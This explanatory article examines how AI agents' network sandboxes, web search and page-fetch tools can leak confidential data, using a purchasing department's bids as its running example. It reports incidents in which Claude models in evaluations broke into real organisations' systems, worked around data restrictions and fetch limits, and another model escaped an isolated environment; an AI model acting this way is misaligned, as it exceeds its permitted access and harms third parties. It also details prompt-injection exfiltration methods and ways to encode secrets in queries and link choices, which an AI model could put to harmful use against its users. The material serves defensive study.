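The purchasing department could use the same approach. A script without access to the bids could first download catalogues from a fixed list of sellers into a folder. The agent could then compare the catalogues with the bids offline. A seller's page might still contain a malicious instruction, but if the agent followed it, its commands couldn't send data anywhere. This arrangement suits routine comparisons of known products, but it works much less well for open-ended searches because the agent can't fetch pages that weren't downloaded beforehand.

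### Data that left through an approved domain

Claude Cowork's proxy had an allowlist that included Anthropic's own API, which the product needs to work. An outside party reported to Anthropic that hidden instructions in a workspace file could lead Claude to upload the user's other files to that API under an attacker's account. The proxy let the data through because the API was on the list. Both the proxy and the virtual machine worked as intended, but the files went to the attacker's account at a company the user trusted.

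Anthropic had thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations, but now suggests treating each entry as a "capability grant" that gives the agent every function the domain offers. Permission to reach Anthropic's API, for example, had included permission to upload files to any Anthropic account, whether or not anyone intended that. A reviewer can therefore judge a proposed entry by what a stranger with an account at that domain could receive through it. A file-sharing service with a reputable owner is still a much riskier entry than a site that only publishes exchange rates.

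The fix adds a second proxy, inside the virtual machine, that intercepts traffic to Anthropic's API and passes only requests that carry the virtual machine's own session token. The proxy also blocks headers (the labelled instructions that accompany a web request) that could make Anthropic's servers fetch something on the agent's behalf, because the servers might contact a destination that the sandbox would have blocked.

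To check the token, the proxy has to read the request. When web traffic is encrypted, an ordinary proxy can identify the host a program is connecting to, but not what the message contains or whose account it uses. Anthropic's proxy intercepts the connection and examines the contents before sending them on.

Anthropic put this proxy in the virtual machine because that is the only place where a request's origin can be identified. On Anthropic's servers, a Cowork request is indistinguishable from one sent by any other customer's program. But code that gained administrator rights inside the virtual machine might be able to interfere with the proxy.

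This is close to Hardy's remedy for the confused deputy. A request to a permitted destination must now also carry proof of whose authority it uses. Claude Code's Git proxy, which attaches the real token itself, applies the same principle.

Both proxies work only if their operator knows which credential a legitimate request should carry. Anthropic knows this for Cowork because it issues the tokens. A purchasing department that allows a supplier's file-sharing site has no such check unless it builds one, because a rule that matches only the site's name can't distinguish the department's account from anyone else's. Wildcards add to the problem. By Anthropic's reasoning, the `*.openai.com` entry in OpenAI's sample policy grants every function of every host under that name, including hosts that don't exist yet.

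OpenAI publishes an example container for Codex whose firewall permits only listed destinations. But it warns that if a user turns off Codex's sandbox inside the container, a malicious project could send out anything stored there, including Codex's own credentials. It recommends this arrangement only for trusted code.

### Environments that were online by mistake

All these rules work only if the network boundary exists. In July 2026, Anthropic found that it was missing in some of its tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which the prompt told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the machines online. Models looking for their simulated targets gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations.

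Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, which ran the test environment, had known about the open connection. The earliest incidents dated from April, and Anthropic discovered them only when it reviewed old transcripts in late July. The two organisations it initially managed to reach hadn't noticed anything either.

The statement in the prompt restricted nothing and led the models to treat real computers as part of the exercise. Anthropic thinks that a prompt acknowledging the internet access might have changed their behaviour, but a later experiment suggests that this would not have been a reliable fix. When Anthropic edited one transcript to make it clearer that the situation was not a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions. The company considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to attack something.

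The models also ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released products, because the tests were meant to measure what the models could do unaided. Anthropic says those safeguards would have blocked the behaviour. Without them, preventing it depended almost entirely on a network boundary that nobody had checked.

Anthropic's first lesson is to validate every path to the internet before a test begins and to monitor the logs while it runs. Reading a sample of transcripts afterwards is a poor substitute. The July review found the problem in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, so someone who read a few hundred would almost certainly have missed it. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that a much larger search brought the number of incidents to four, all in evaluations built by the same partner.

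A direct test takes much less effort. Before the model starts, a short script inside the environment can try to reach an outside address, and the attempt should fail. If there is a proxy, the script should also check that a program can reach a listed site, can't reach an unlisted one, and can't connect by bypassing the proxy. Codex users can run these checks with a command that runs any program under Codex's sandbox. On a Mac, it can also log what the sandbox blocked.

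Such a test finds a connection that someone left open. It would not have prevented the incident that prompted Anthropic's review, when OpenAI's models escaped an isolated environment through a previously unknown flaw. That kind of failure calls for monitoring during the run. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published after the July report, describes a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it stops the tool call from running, ends the task and alerts a person.

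Anthropic also searched transcripts of its recent internal evaluations for similar problems. In tests that used its own sandbox software, it found no case of a model breaking out to reach forbidden resources. It did find that models had exploited various misconfigurations, though none of these led to a compromise outside the sandbox. At least in these records, setup mistakes were more common than flaws in the sandbox itself.

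### Anthropic's end to live access in evaluations

On October 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed more cases. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four categories: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, working around a restriction on data that required a token or a fee, and bypassing limits in the fetch tool. Anthropic says the cases found so far had minimal real-world impact and were significantly less severe than the earlier incidents.

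Anthropic nevertheless switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that access will stay off until the company has confirmed that its new monitoring tools catch such behaviour reliably. Anthropic says the tools blocked every case in the report. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because the company already knew about those cases and the next one may look different, so it is reasonable to wait for a broader test.

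Anthropic's second reason for caution was that its alignment training was not yet sufficient for skills such as search and computer use, according to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026). If developers can't rely on training to keep a model within limits on the open web, and the monitoring is still unproven, the remaining control is to close the network.

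Rijo notes that Anthropic published neither the number of incidents nor the share of runs affected, so it is hard to judge how common the problem was. Most of the incidents were discovered in the review that began in July, which first covered cybersecurity tests and later expanded to other runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic is still searching lower-risk transcripts, its own everyday use of Claude, and the training environments in which Claude has internet access.

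The decision makes some tests less realistic. An evaluation of how well a model researches a question on the web now needs stored pages or imitation websites, which can't reproduce everything a live site does. A domain allowlist would have kept more of the realism. But some of the tests under review gave Claude internet access on purpose, so that it could attempt real-world tasks, and an allowlist doesn't stop a model from misusing a site it needs for its task.

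## Web search from inside an offline sandbox

A sandbox's network rules don't apply to web search, because a program outside the sandbox sends the model's query to the search service and returns the results as text.

### Who carries out the search

In Anthropic's API, the company's servers run the searches the model requests. According to Anthropic's *Web search tool*, the model tends to search for facts that change, such as prices, and to answer directly when the facts are stable. After a search, its answer cites the pages it used.

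The buyer's computer connects only to the API, which it has to reach anyway to use the model. There is no separate search connection to block, so a firewall that lets the model work also lets it search.

Some companies use the Claude Desktop app with a model hosted by another provider, such as Google Cloud or Microsoft. In its documentation for this setup, Anthropic says the list of hosts the sandbox may contact does not apply to web search. Usually the provider runs the search on its own servers. An administrator can instead choose a search server built into the desktop app, which sends queries to Brave, Tavily, Exa or a server the company runs. This built-in server runs on the user's machine but outside the sandbox, so the list doesn't cover it either. But its queries pass through the company's firewall, which can block them without blocking access to the model.

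A setting's name can hide this distinction. CassidyAI, which makes workplace agents, gives administrators a switch called "Enable internet access". Turning it off blocks all outbound traffic from the agent's code, but CassidyAI notes that the switch does not control web search, page fetching or connections to other services. An administrator who turned it off to protect confidential bids could easily believe that the agent was offline.

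### What a query gives away

Suppose a supplier called Northgate has bid $18,400 to supply a K-40 pump. The purchasing agent could search for "K-40 pump price", which names only the product, or for "K-40 pump cheaper than Northgate bid $18,400", which gives the search service the supplier's name and confidential price. The model might write either query without an attacker's help, and neither query passes through the sandbox.

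The model writes the query on its host's servers, so the host sees it whichever search service the buyer's company chooses. The host has already received the bids in the model's context, so the new disclosure is to the search service. A company can avoid that disclosure by running its own search server over an index on its own network, but the agent will then find only what the index contains.

An outsider who plants an instruction on a web page normally can't read a search company's records. A careless query may break a confidentiality agreement with Northgate, but it exposes information to a rival less directly than a request to the rival's own website would. The flaw in Notion's agents was more serious because their search tool also accepted web addresses.

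Queries that name only products can also reveal information when combined. If the agent looks up five pumps in a row, the search service could infer the department's shortlist.

A filter could check each query for the bid prices before sending it. This would catch many accidental leaks but would be much weaker against deliberate ones. A bid in whole dollars below $1 million has a million possible values, so specifying it takes log₂(1,000,000) ≈ 20 bits. Five words chosen freely from a vocabulary of 10,000 can carry 5 × log₂(10,000) ≈ 66 bits, so a five-word query could encode three bids without using any digits. It is safer if the part of the agent that runs searches receives only the names of the pumps.

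### What the results bring in

Search results can contain false prices, and they can also contain a stranger's instruction to include competing bids in the next search query. The offline shell would not stop the agent from sending that query. If the instruction told the agent to upload the bids with a script, the upload would still fail because the script would have no network connection.

The consequences can go beyond a wrong answer or a leaked price. Vaughan (2026), in *Indexed Web Search*, cites a May 2026 demonstration by the security company Cymulate that a malicious web page could make Codex run an attacker's code on Windows. The demonstration does not indicate how often such an attack would succeed.

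Developers can only partly screen search results from Anthropic's API. Each result has a readable address, title and date, but the page content is encrypted. The application has to send this content back unchanged in later requests, and only the API decrypts it. The application can read up to 150 characters of each passage the model cites. It can reject a result with a suspicious address, but it can't scan the full text for injected instructions, so Anthropic has to do that.

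A company that runs its own search server for Claude Desktop can screen the text before returning it. The app accepts at most ten results and cuts each excerpt to 600 characters, which limits the excerpts to 6,000 characters per search. This limit makes the text easier to check but doesn't prevent prompt injection, because an instruction can fit into one sentence.

Newer versions of Anthropic's tool also let Claude write code that filters the results, so that only what the code selects enters the context. Anthropic added this feature to save tokens, and its effect on security is probably modest. The code selects for relevance, so it may well keep a hostile sentence in the middle of a useful price list. The feature is not eligible for Anthropic's zero-data-retention arrangement, so companies that depend on that arrangement have to make the model call the search tool directly.

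### Codex's three search settings

OpenAI's *Config basics* describes three values for Codex's search setting:

| Setting | Source of the results | Contacts live pages? | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached | An index of web results that OpenAI maintains | No | By default, for tasks on the user's machine |
| Live | The web at the time of the search | Yes | When the user selects it, or by default in full-access mode |
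| Disabled | None | No | When the user or an administrator turns search off |

Full-access mode removes the sandbox, and one common way of turning it on also removes approval prompts. The switch to live search adds little to the risk of data leaving, because the agent's commands could already send the bids anywhere. The larger effect is that the agent starts reading live pages, which could mislead it, while nothing restricts what it can do.

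This default can also affect careful users. If Codex's sandbox can't start inside a container, OpenAI suggests setting up the container to provide the isolation and running Codex in full-access mode inside it. Search then defaults to live results, even if the container has a strict firewall, because OpenAI supplies the search. Users who follow this advice should select cached search explicitly.

Administrators can enforce the choice with a list of permitted search modes. According to OpenAI's *Managed configuration*, if the list contains only cached search, live search is blocked even in full-access sessions, and an empty list turns search off. Users can always disable search. OpenAI's published settings for its own staff permit only cached search.

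Enforcement depends on where the administrator stores the list. If it is in OpenAI's cloud service, Codex downloads it and keeps a signed copy. When Codex has no valid copy and the download fails, it starts without the restrictions. Refusing to start, or falling back to cached search, would be a safer default. For now, administrators can put the same list in a system file on each computer, which Codex can read without a download.

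In June 2026, Codex gained a fourth mode, called indexed search. Vaughan explains that it runs queries live but lets the agent open only pages that OpenAI's servers have approved. Users can't add to the approved pages. He recommends it as an upgrade from cached search and rates its risk of prompt injection as low, but notes that the short excerpts in search results could still contain instructions. His rating doesn't cover the data an agent could leak through its queries, which indexed search may protect less well than cached search because it runs them live.

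### What cached search protects, and what it costs

With cached search, the agent doesn't contact any website when it searches, so a site's owner can't receive data through the request or show the agent a different page from the one OpenAI stored. ChatGPT has a similar option for some organisations. OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces* says this option is also designed to make queries less likely to reach an outside search provider, depending on the organisation's setup.

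OpenAI warns that cached search results can still contain malicious instructions and tells users to treat them as untrusted, although Vaughan describes the stored content as sanitised. An attacker can publish a page and wait for OpenAI to index it. A query can also still include a confidential price, though cached search reduces the number of companies that might see it.

The cost is that information may be old or missing. OpenAI doesn't promise to refresh any page by a particular time, and ChatGPT can't always tell the user when OpenAI stored a page. Pages are more likely to be missing or out of date if they:

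- block automated visitors
- require a login
- load their content through scripts
- are new or rarely visited

Catalogues of industrial pumps often fit this description. The buyer could unknowingly compare this year's bids with last year's prices because there is no date to check.

Amazon's cloud service also uses stored content by default, and a separate permission controls access to the live web. AWS's *Web Search* notes that when a page is not in the cache, the model may tell the user or answer from the best information it has. In a price table, a blank cell is much better than a guess, so the buyer can ask the agent to leave a cell blank when the page isn't cached, although the model may not always comply. When a particular page matters, OpenAI recommends uploading it or pasting in its text, which also lets the buyer record the date of the price.

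### Comparing the controls

OpenAI's search defaults vary by product. In the Responses API, which developers use to build their own applications, search uses the live web unless the developer requests stored results, according to OpenAI's *Web search*. In the newer Agents API, search is off until the developer adds it, and then it uses the live web. A developer used to Codex might wrongly expect stored results from both.

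Google Cloud offers Anthropic's search tool with the Claude models it hosts. Google Cloud's *Web search* describes the same limits on domains and number of searches, and refers administrators to organisation-wide policies that control access to models.

| Product | Is search on by default? | Default results | Domain filter | Other limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex on a user's machine | Yes | Stored | Allowed list | Administrators can restrict modes |
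| OpenAI Responses API | No | Live | Up to 100 allowed or 100 blocked | Amount of text returned |
| OpenAI Agents API | No | Live | Up to 100 allowed | Amount of text returned |
| Anthropic Messages API | No | Live | Allowed or blocked list | Number of searches per turn |
| Claude Managed Agents | Yes | Live | Allowed or blocked list | No cap on searches |
| Claude Desktop with another provider | Yes with Google Cloud and Microsoft; needs setup with Amazon | Depends on the search service | Sandbox list does not apply | Administrators can choose the service or turn search off |
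| Claude on Google Cloud | No | Live | Allowed or blocked list | Number of searches per turn |

An older version of OpenAI's tool, which developers can still use, ignores the setting that limits searches to stored results. A developer could turn on the setting, get no error, and still be searching the live web. A tool that can't apply a security setting should reject the request so that the developer finds out.

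Domain filters determine which sites can appear in the results. If the buyer's company lists five sellers it trusts, the filter keeps out most text from strangers, but the search service still receives whatever the model put in the query. These filters protect much better against false prices and prompt injection than against leaks. A network allowlist for shell commands, by contrast, mainly limits where data can go.

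Anthropic also lets an organisation set its own domain list. Individual requests can narrow this list but not widen it, so a carelessly written application can't search beyond the organisation's limits.

A cap on searches is a weak defence against leaks, because a single query can disclose a bid. Anthropic expects one to three searches for a single fact and ten or more for a comparison, so a limit high enough for the purchasing agent to finish its work would still allow a query that leaks the bid. The cap is more useful for stopping an agent that keeps searching without making progress, since each search costs one cent on top of the tokens.

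Companies can look for leaks afterwards if they keep the text of the queries, but they can't take this for granted:

- OpenAI's API usually includes the queries in its record of a search, but not always.
- Anthropic's API lets developers leave out the records of searches that Claude made through its filtering code.
- Claude Desktop can report every search to a company's monitoring system, but it includes the query text only if an administrator asks for it.

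A purchasing department that handles confidential bids should log the text of search queries and restrict who can read the logs, because a bid leaked in a query would appear in the logs too.

### ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode

Lockdown Mode combines cached search with restrictions on ChatGPT's other outside connections. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* described it as a setting for a small group of users at high risk, such as executives. In June 2026, OpenAI began offering it to personal accounts, including free ones. Willison (2026) welcomed the release and related it to his three conditions for data theft.

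The mode is meant to block the last step of such a theft, when the data leaves. OpenAI turns off the relevant tools outright, so the protection doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack. As of December 2026, OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* lists these restrictions:

- Web browsing uses only cached content.
- Deep research, which produces long reports from many sources, and agent mode are unavailable.
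- ChatGPT can't download files to analyse.
- Users can't give network access to code from Canvas, ChatGPT's editor for documents and code.
- ChatGPT may not display images in ordinary answers or retrieve them from the web.

People can still upload their own files, so the buyer could upload both the bids and the catalogues and have ChatGPT compare them. But a catalogue could contain a hidden instruction that makes the comparison wrong. OpenAI acknowledges this risk and says the mode doesn't guarantee that no data will leak.

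Lockdown Mode has no effect on network access in Codex, so a buyer who turned it on in ChatGPT and then gave the same bids to Codex would get no extra protection. The company would have to restrict Codex's search and network settings separately.

Connected apps are the other main gap. On personal accounts, Lockdown Mode blocks live access to outside services and changes made through apps when these conflict with its protections. In workspaces managed by an organisation, it doesn't automatically disable every app, so administrators decide which ones to allow. OpenAI advises them to consider who could see the result of an action. For example, letting ChatGPT post to a shared page is risky, even in a trusted app, if an attacker could read that page. Anthropic similarly advises judging an approved domain by everything an agent can do there.

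Personal users can turn the mode off for a single chat when they need a current web page, but that chat may contain their confidential files. It would be safer to run the live search in a new chat without the files. In a managed workspace, a workspace owner has to remove the restriction by changing the user's role.

Some organisations have offline search without the rest of Lockdown Mode, and ChatGPT may not show them that offline search is on. OpenAI tells administrators to ask its staff if they need to be certain. An old search result or a page that ChatGPT can't open may suggest that offline search is active, but neither proves it.

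### Measuring leaks through search

OpenAI's and Anthropic's documentation for these search tools gives no figures for how often queries contain confidential data or how often search results successfully manipulate the agent. The Notion and Cymulate cases show that serious failures can happen, but a purchasing department can't use them to estimate how likely one is in its own work.

A department could measure the first risk by giving the agent invented bids, each with a distinctive price and supplier name, and logging its queries during the usual price comparison. Staff could then search the logs for the invented details. They would also need to read some of the queries, because a phrase such as "under nineteen thousand" reveals a price without repeating it.

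A second set of runs could include a test page with a harmless instruction, such as to add a made-up word to the next search. If that word appeared in a later query, that would show the agent had followed an instruction from untrusted text. Comparing runs with and without a domain filter would show how much the filter helped.

Even if none of 300 independent runs leaked anything, the true leak rate could be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. A department that makes 500 comparisons a year could expect up to five leaks a year at that rate. It would need about 3,000 clean runs to lower that limit to one leak every two years, and it would have to repeat the test whenever the model or the search tool changed. Keeping the bids out of the part of the agent that searches would take less work and would prevent these leaks.

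## Which web addresses an agent may open

An agent's search query goes to a search company, but its request to open a page goes to whoever runs the site, which could be an attacker or, for the purchasing department, one of the bidders. A fetch tool can therefore leak data more directly than a search tool, even though it is only meant to read pages.

### How reading a page sends data

A program retrieves a web page by sending the page's address to the site. In the address `seller.example/pumps?model=K-40`, for example, the part after the question mark identifies the pump. If the model added Northgate's confidential price to the address as `&note=18400`, the seller's server would probably ignore the addition and return the usual page. But the full address would stay in the server's log, where the seller could read the price.

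OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) points out that the user may never notice such a request, because an agent can make it in the background while previewing a link or loading an image. A data-retention agreement with the model's provider doesn't help either, because, as Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* warns, website owners may keep anything they receive in an address.

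In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) measured how often a malicious page could cause this kind of leak. They asked an agent built on a small open model, Qwen 2.5 7B, to summarise pages containing hidden instructions. Data reached the attacker's server in 423 of 480 runs, and in 95% of the successful attacks the agent's answer looked harmless. No data leaked in 120 runs with ordinary pages.

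They made the attack easy by placing the secret directly in the model's context and giving the model almost no safety instructions, so these rates don't apply to current commercial agents. The comparison of defences is more useful. With 30 runs for each, they found:

| Defence | Runs in which data leaked |
|---|---|
| None | 30 |
| A warning not to follow instructions from web pages | 20 |
| Tags marking web content as untrusted | 30 |
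| Both the warning and the tags | 17 |
| A list of approved domains | 0 |

With the domain list in place, the agent still tried to send the data in every run, but the harness blocked the requests. The experiment shows that a program can enforce a rule the model does not follow. However, it is not evidence that a domain list is hard to bypass, because no sensible list would include the attacker's domain.

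### Approved domains and redirects

According to Anthropic's *Server tools*, a developer can give the company's search and fetch tools a list of domains to allow or a list to block, but not both in one request. An entry for `example.com` also covers all its subdomains, whereas the same entry in Codex's network rules covers only that host. Someone who copied an allowlist from Codex to Anthropic's API could therefore permit more than they intended.

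An entry with a path, such as `example.com/blog`, works for search but never matches an address in the fetch tool, which compares only domains. In a blocklist, such an entry blocks no fetches, and people may not notice. Saltzer and Schroeder saw this danger in lists of prohibitions.

Even a correct list of approved domains may not stop data from leaking. Willison (2025) considers such a list much stronger protection than Anthropic's other restrictions on fetching, but only if none of the domains can be used to pass data to an outsider, which he calls "a tricky proposition". The purchasing department's problem is more basic, because the sites it most needs belong to sellers, some of whom are competing for the contract. A list of approved sellers would keep the bids from strangers, but not from competing sellers who could profit from seeing them.

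A filter that checks only the first address would also miss a redirect to an attacker's site. Many reputable sites forward visitors to other addresses, and OpenAI warns that attackers can sometimes use this to send a request through a trusted domain to their own.

The remedy is to check the new address at each redirect before contacting it. Lan and colleagues recommend combining domain lists with analysis of the whole chain of redirects. In their experiment, a defence called redirect detection blocked every leak, but it looked for numerical addresses, suspicious domain endings and words such as "steal", so the result doesn't show how well a check on each redirect would work.

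Checking every redirect will also block some harmless ones, for example when a company has moved its catalogue to a new domain. The harness could report the new domain to the user, who can decide whether to add it to the list.

### Rules about where an address came from

Anthropic's fetch tool has a second restriction, which applies to whole addresses. When Anthropic released the tool in September 2025, it could open only addresses that had already appeared in a user's message, the results of the developer's own tools, or earlier search or fetch results. If a hostile page asked Claude to add a bid to the end of an address, the tool would not open the new address because that exact address had not appeared before.

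The harness can enforce this rule by comparing text, without judging anyone's intentions. But Willison noticed two weak points. Many applications paste emails or documents into what the API treats as the user's message, so the harness can treat a stranger's web address as one the user provided. The results of a developer's own tools may also contain text from strangers.

Tool results can also contain text that Claude wrote. If Claude runs a command that prints an address, or causes an error message that quotes one, the address appears in a tool result, and the fetch tool accepts it by default. According to Anthropic's *Web fetch 工具*, the Chinese edition of the tool's documentation, developers can now prevent this with the `url_sources` setting, which lets them turn off any of the three sources of addresses or accept results only from particular tools.

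A developer can list the tools whose addresses the agent may open, or list the tools to exclude. Listing the accepted tools is safer, because an exclusion list automatically allows addresses from any tool the developer adds later.

The current tool also refuses addresses that appear to contain a password or access key, unless the user's message or the developer's standing instructions included that credential. This protects recognisable secrets, but it wouldn't protect a bid, which is just a number.

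### How much a choice of address can reveal

Under the source rule, the model can't write an address, but it still chooses which permitted address to open, and that choice can carry information. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Liang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) puts the capacity of one choice among *m* links at log₂ *m* bits, so a choice among four links can carry two bits.

The same reasoning gives a limit for a whole session. Suppose that the agent has *m* permitted addresses at each step, can stop at any point, and can make at most *k* fetches. It then has at most *m* + 1 options at each step, so someone who sees every request can distinguish at most (*m* + 1)ᵏ different sequences. Leaving aside the timing of the requests, the most information that can pass is:

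*k* × log₂(*m* + 1) bits

With 31 addresses and ten fetches, the agent can reveal at most 10 × log₂ 32 = 50 bits, which is enough for two bids at about 20 bits each.

A single address that the model writes freely can carry far more. If it has 2,000 characters and each can be any of 64 symbols, it carries 6 bits per character, or 12,000 bits in total, enough for about 600 bids. The rule against constructing addresses is therefore valuable even though it doesn't stop every leak.

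A real leak would usually be smaller than the limit. In one test by Liang and colleagues, an observer who saw which link the agent opened could infer which of four options matched its task 93.8% of the time, but accuracy fell to 50% with 16 options. The formula also assumes that one observer sees every request. If the 31 addresses belong to 31 unconnected companies, each company sees only the visits to its own page.

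### Following links from a page

The 50-bit limit depends on a short list of addresses that outsiders can't add to. If the agent may open links from pages it has already fetched, the owner of a page can write the list and point every link to their own server.

A page with 1,000 links raises the limit for ten fetches from 50 bits to about 100. Doubling the number of links adds only about one more bit per fetch. But each new page can supply new links, so only a cap on fetches limits the total. The agent still obeys the rule against constructing addresses, because the site's owner constructed them.

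In July 2026, Willison (2026) reported that the researcher Ayush Paul had exploited this permission to extract a user's name, home city and employer from Claude. Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally. It fixed the problem by stopping the fetch tool from opening links that appeared only in pages the tool had fetched, a change also reported in Hackaday's *This Week In Security*. Claude can still open an address that the user supplies or that a search returns, but the owner of a fetched page can no longer add to the list of permitted addresses by putting links on the page.

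Willison was describing Claude's chat app, but the documentation for Anthropic's API still lists earlier fetch results as a permitted source by default. Developers who want the same protection have to use `url_sources` to accept addresses from search results but not from fetched pages. Many developers never change a default, so the API would be safer if link following were off by default.

Liang and colleagues show that the links an agent chooses to follow can reveal private information even when the agent never puts any of it into an address. Across four agents and three models, they reconstructed the topics of users' questions from these choices with an average F1 score of 0.89. F1 combines the share of inferred topics that were right with the share of real topics they found, and has a maximum of 1. Four existing defences, including one based on information-flow control, lowered the score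 by no more than 0.03.

The test favoured the attacker, because the researchers planted their links on pages that earlier runs had shown the agents would visit. But it still shows why inspecting the text of requests isn't enough. A seller could learn which pump the department favours from an agent that opens only relevant pages and follows every rule about private data.

Liang and colleagues address this by fetching pages without regard to the user's task. Their system downloads the resources linked from a page, up to a fixed limit, and the agent chooses among the local copies. If the system always requests the same pages in the same order, only one sequence is possible, so the sequence carries log₂ 1 = 0 bits of information. When the agent needs something outside the stored set, the system requests it together with randomly chosen pages, in a shuffled order.

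This reduced the F1 score for users' questions from 0.89 to 0.39. It also increased the pages fetched per question from 6.5 to 27.9, although the models' running time rose by only about 30%. The extra traffic may be acceptable for a few confidential purchases but would be wasteful for routine browsing.

### Addresses already in a public index

OpenAI took a different approach in January 2026. It maintains an index of public web addresses, which it builds with a crawler, a program that explores the web automatically. The crawler has no access to users' conversations or accounts. Before an agent opens an address automatically, OpenAI checks whether the index contains that exact address:

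1. If it does, the agent can open the page.
2. If it doesn't, OpenAI either tells the agent to try another site or shows the user a warning with the address in it.

An address that the crawler found independently is unlikely to contain a particular user's secret. If a model added Northgate's price to a seller's address, the new address would almost certainly not be in the index. The check also helps with redirects through trusted sites, because an address with private data added would fail at the first step, whatever its domain.

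OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* calls the mechanism Safe Url. Safe Url also covers navigation in Atlas, the company's browser, and searches and navigation in Deep Research. OpenAI says the check protects only against leaks through the address itself, so an indexed page, like a cached search result, can still mislead the agent.

Unlike cached search, this check lets the agent contact the live site, so the choice of page can still leak data. OpenAI acknowledges this gap, according to *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, an Embrace The Red post by a security researcher who reported the original problem to OpenAI in 2023. The number of permitted addresses, *m*, now counts every indexed page whose visits the attacker can see. For a site with a million such pages, one fetch could carry about 20 bits, enough for one bid. A free-form address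 of 2,000 characters could carry 600 times as much.

Addresses from search results have a similar weakness, because the agent can change the list by changing its query. Anthropic's fix therefore doesn't guarantee a small *m*, but it makes a leak harder, since the attacker's pages have to appear in the search results before the agent can open them.

Embrace The Red suggests keeping a copy of each page for a few minutes and preventing the agent from visiting the same address twice in a session. With 31 addresses and ten fetches, a ban on repeat visits lowers the limit only from 50 bits to about 47. The ban matters more in a long session because, without a cap on fetches, repeat visits could carry an unlimited amount of data, while 31 addresses opened at most once each can carry about 114 bits.

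Hiding the order of the visits helps more. If the harness collected all ten requests and sent them in a random order, the site's owner would learn only which pages the agent chose, and the limit would fall to about 26 bits. The agent would have to choose all ten pages before reading any of them, so this works better for a fixed list of pumps than for open-ended research.

Even a good check works only in products that apply it. OpenAI introduced an early version in December 2023, but according to Embrace The Red, the company's macOS and iOS apps lacked it in places. Companies can reduce this risk by having all their products fetch pages through one shared service that performs the check.

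### Limits on length and number

Anthropic's API does not fetch addresses longer than 250 characters. At 6 bits per character, a free-form address of that length could still carry 1,500 bits, enough for about 75 bids. One bid fits in four characters, so no practical length limit would protect it.

Claude Code appears to have a looser length limit. In an unofficial copy of its source code on the code-hosting site Tangled, a programmer's comment explains that the limit was raised from 250 characters to 2,000 because some customers' legitimate links were too long. The programmer argued that the main protection was the user's approval of each domain, and that Claude Code had other ways to leak data anyway. The first argument is reasonable, because once the user has approved a hostile domain, either limit is long enough to leak a bid.

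Length matters even less when the agent can only choose from existing addresses, since the formula depends on the number of addresses and fetches. A length limit is then mainly a backup in case a tool result adds an address written by the model to the permitted list.

A cap on how many addresses an agent may open is more useful. *Exfiltration of personal information from ChatGPT via prompt injection (2024)* reports that ChatGPT at the time opened at most ten addresses per prompt, which limited one attack to ten characters per prompt. However, ten characters could include a complete bid, and the count restarted with each prompt.

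Anthropic's API has no cap on fetches by default. A developer can set one for each turn, and failed fetches count towards it, but Claude Managed Agents doesn't support this setting. Lan and colleagues recommend limiting requests over a whole session and examining them together, because a secret spread over several requests may not be recognisable in any one of them.

The table shows the most that ten fetches could reveal under different rules, if one observer saw every request. The last row assumes that the list of pages doesn't depend on private data.

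| Addresses the agent may open | Maximum leak | Whole-dollar bids |
|---|---|---|
| Any, up to 2,000 characters | 120,000 bits | About 6,000 |
| Any, up to 250 characters | 15,000 bits | About 750 |
| One of 1,000 links at each step | 100 bits | 5 |
| One of 31 fixed addresses at each step | 50 bits | 2 |
| The same 31, with no repeats | 47 bits | 2 |
| The same 31, with no repeats and in random order | 26 bits | 1 |
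| The same ten pages every time, in the same order | 0 bits | 0 |

Most of the reduction comes from preventing the model from writing addresses. But the later rows also matter for a secret as small as a bid, and only the last one rules out a leak. A script that downloads the same catalogue pages every time, before the agent starts, would meet the last row's condition.

### What the restrictions cost

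Restrictions on which addresses an agent may open often block signed links, which are temporary addresses that a storage service can create for private files. Each address contains a long code, and anyone with the full address can download the file. If a supplier shares its catalogue through a signed link, the link may exceed Anthropic's length limit, look as though it contains a credential, and be missing from OpenAI's index.

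Pasting the link into the conversation solves part of the problem. Anthropic's tool accepts a credential the user supplies, and Embrace The Red understands that ChatGPT treats an address from the user as safe for that chat. The length limit in Anthropic's API still applies. The buyer can instead download the catalogue and put it in the agent's workspace.

Rules against following links also get in the way of ordinary browsing. A search may return the front page of a seller's catalogue, which links to a page for each pump. The agent can read the front page but can't open the K-40's page unless it finds that address through another search or the buyer pastes it in. A developer could allow links only within a few approved domains, which would work well for a public standards body or a manufacturer that isn't bidding. Allowing links on a bidder's site would again give the agent a way to send information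 to a company that shouldn't see the other bids.

OpenAI's check interrupts users less often on well-known public pages and more often on new or obscure ones. One of OpenAI's objections to strict domain lists is that frequent warnings teach people to click through without thinking. Its own check could have the same effect on a buyer whose suppliers have small, rarely visited websites that the crawler has missed.

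Anthropic's fetch tool may return a stored page by default, so prices can be out of date, as with cached search. Newer versions let developers request a fresh page, which Anthropic recommends only when the user asks for current information or the source changes quickly. Each result includes the time of retrieval, so the agent can put a date beside every price. The buyer could then request fresh copies of only the oldest pages, to limit how many visits the site's owner can observe.

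## Image search, image upload and image display

An agent can search for images by text, search with an image the user already has, or show a remote image in its answer. The shell sandbox doesn't cover any of these operations. Products often grant permission for all three together, although each sends different data to a different party.

| Operation | Who makes the request | What leaves | Who receives it |
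|---|---|---|---|
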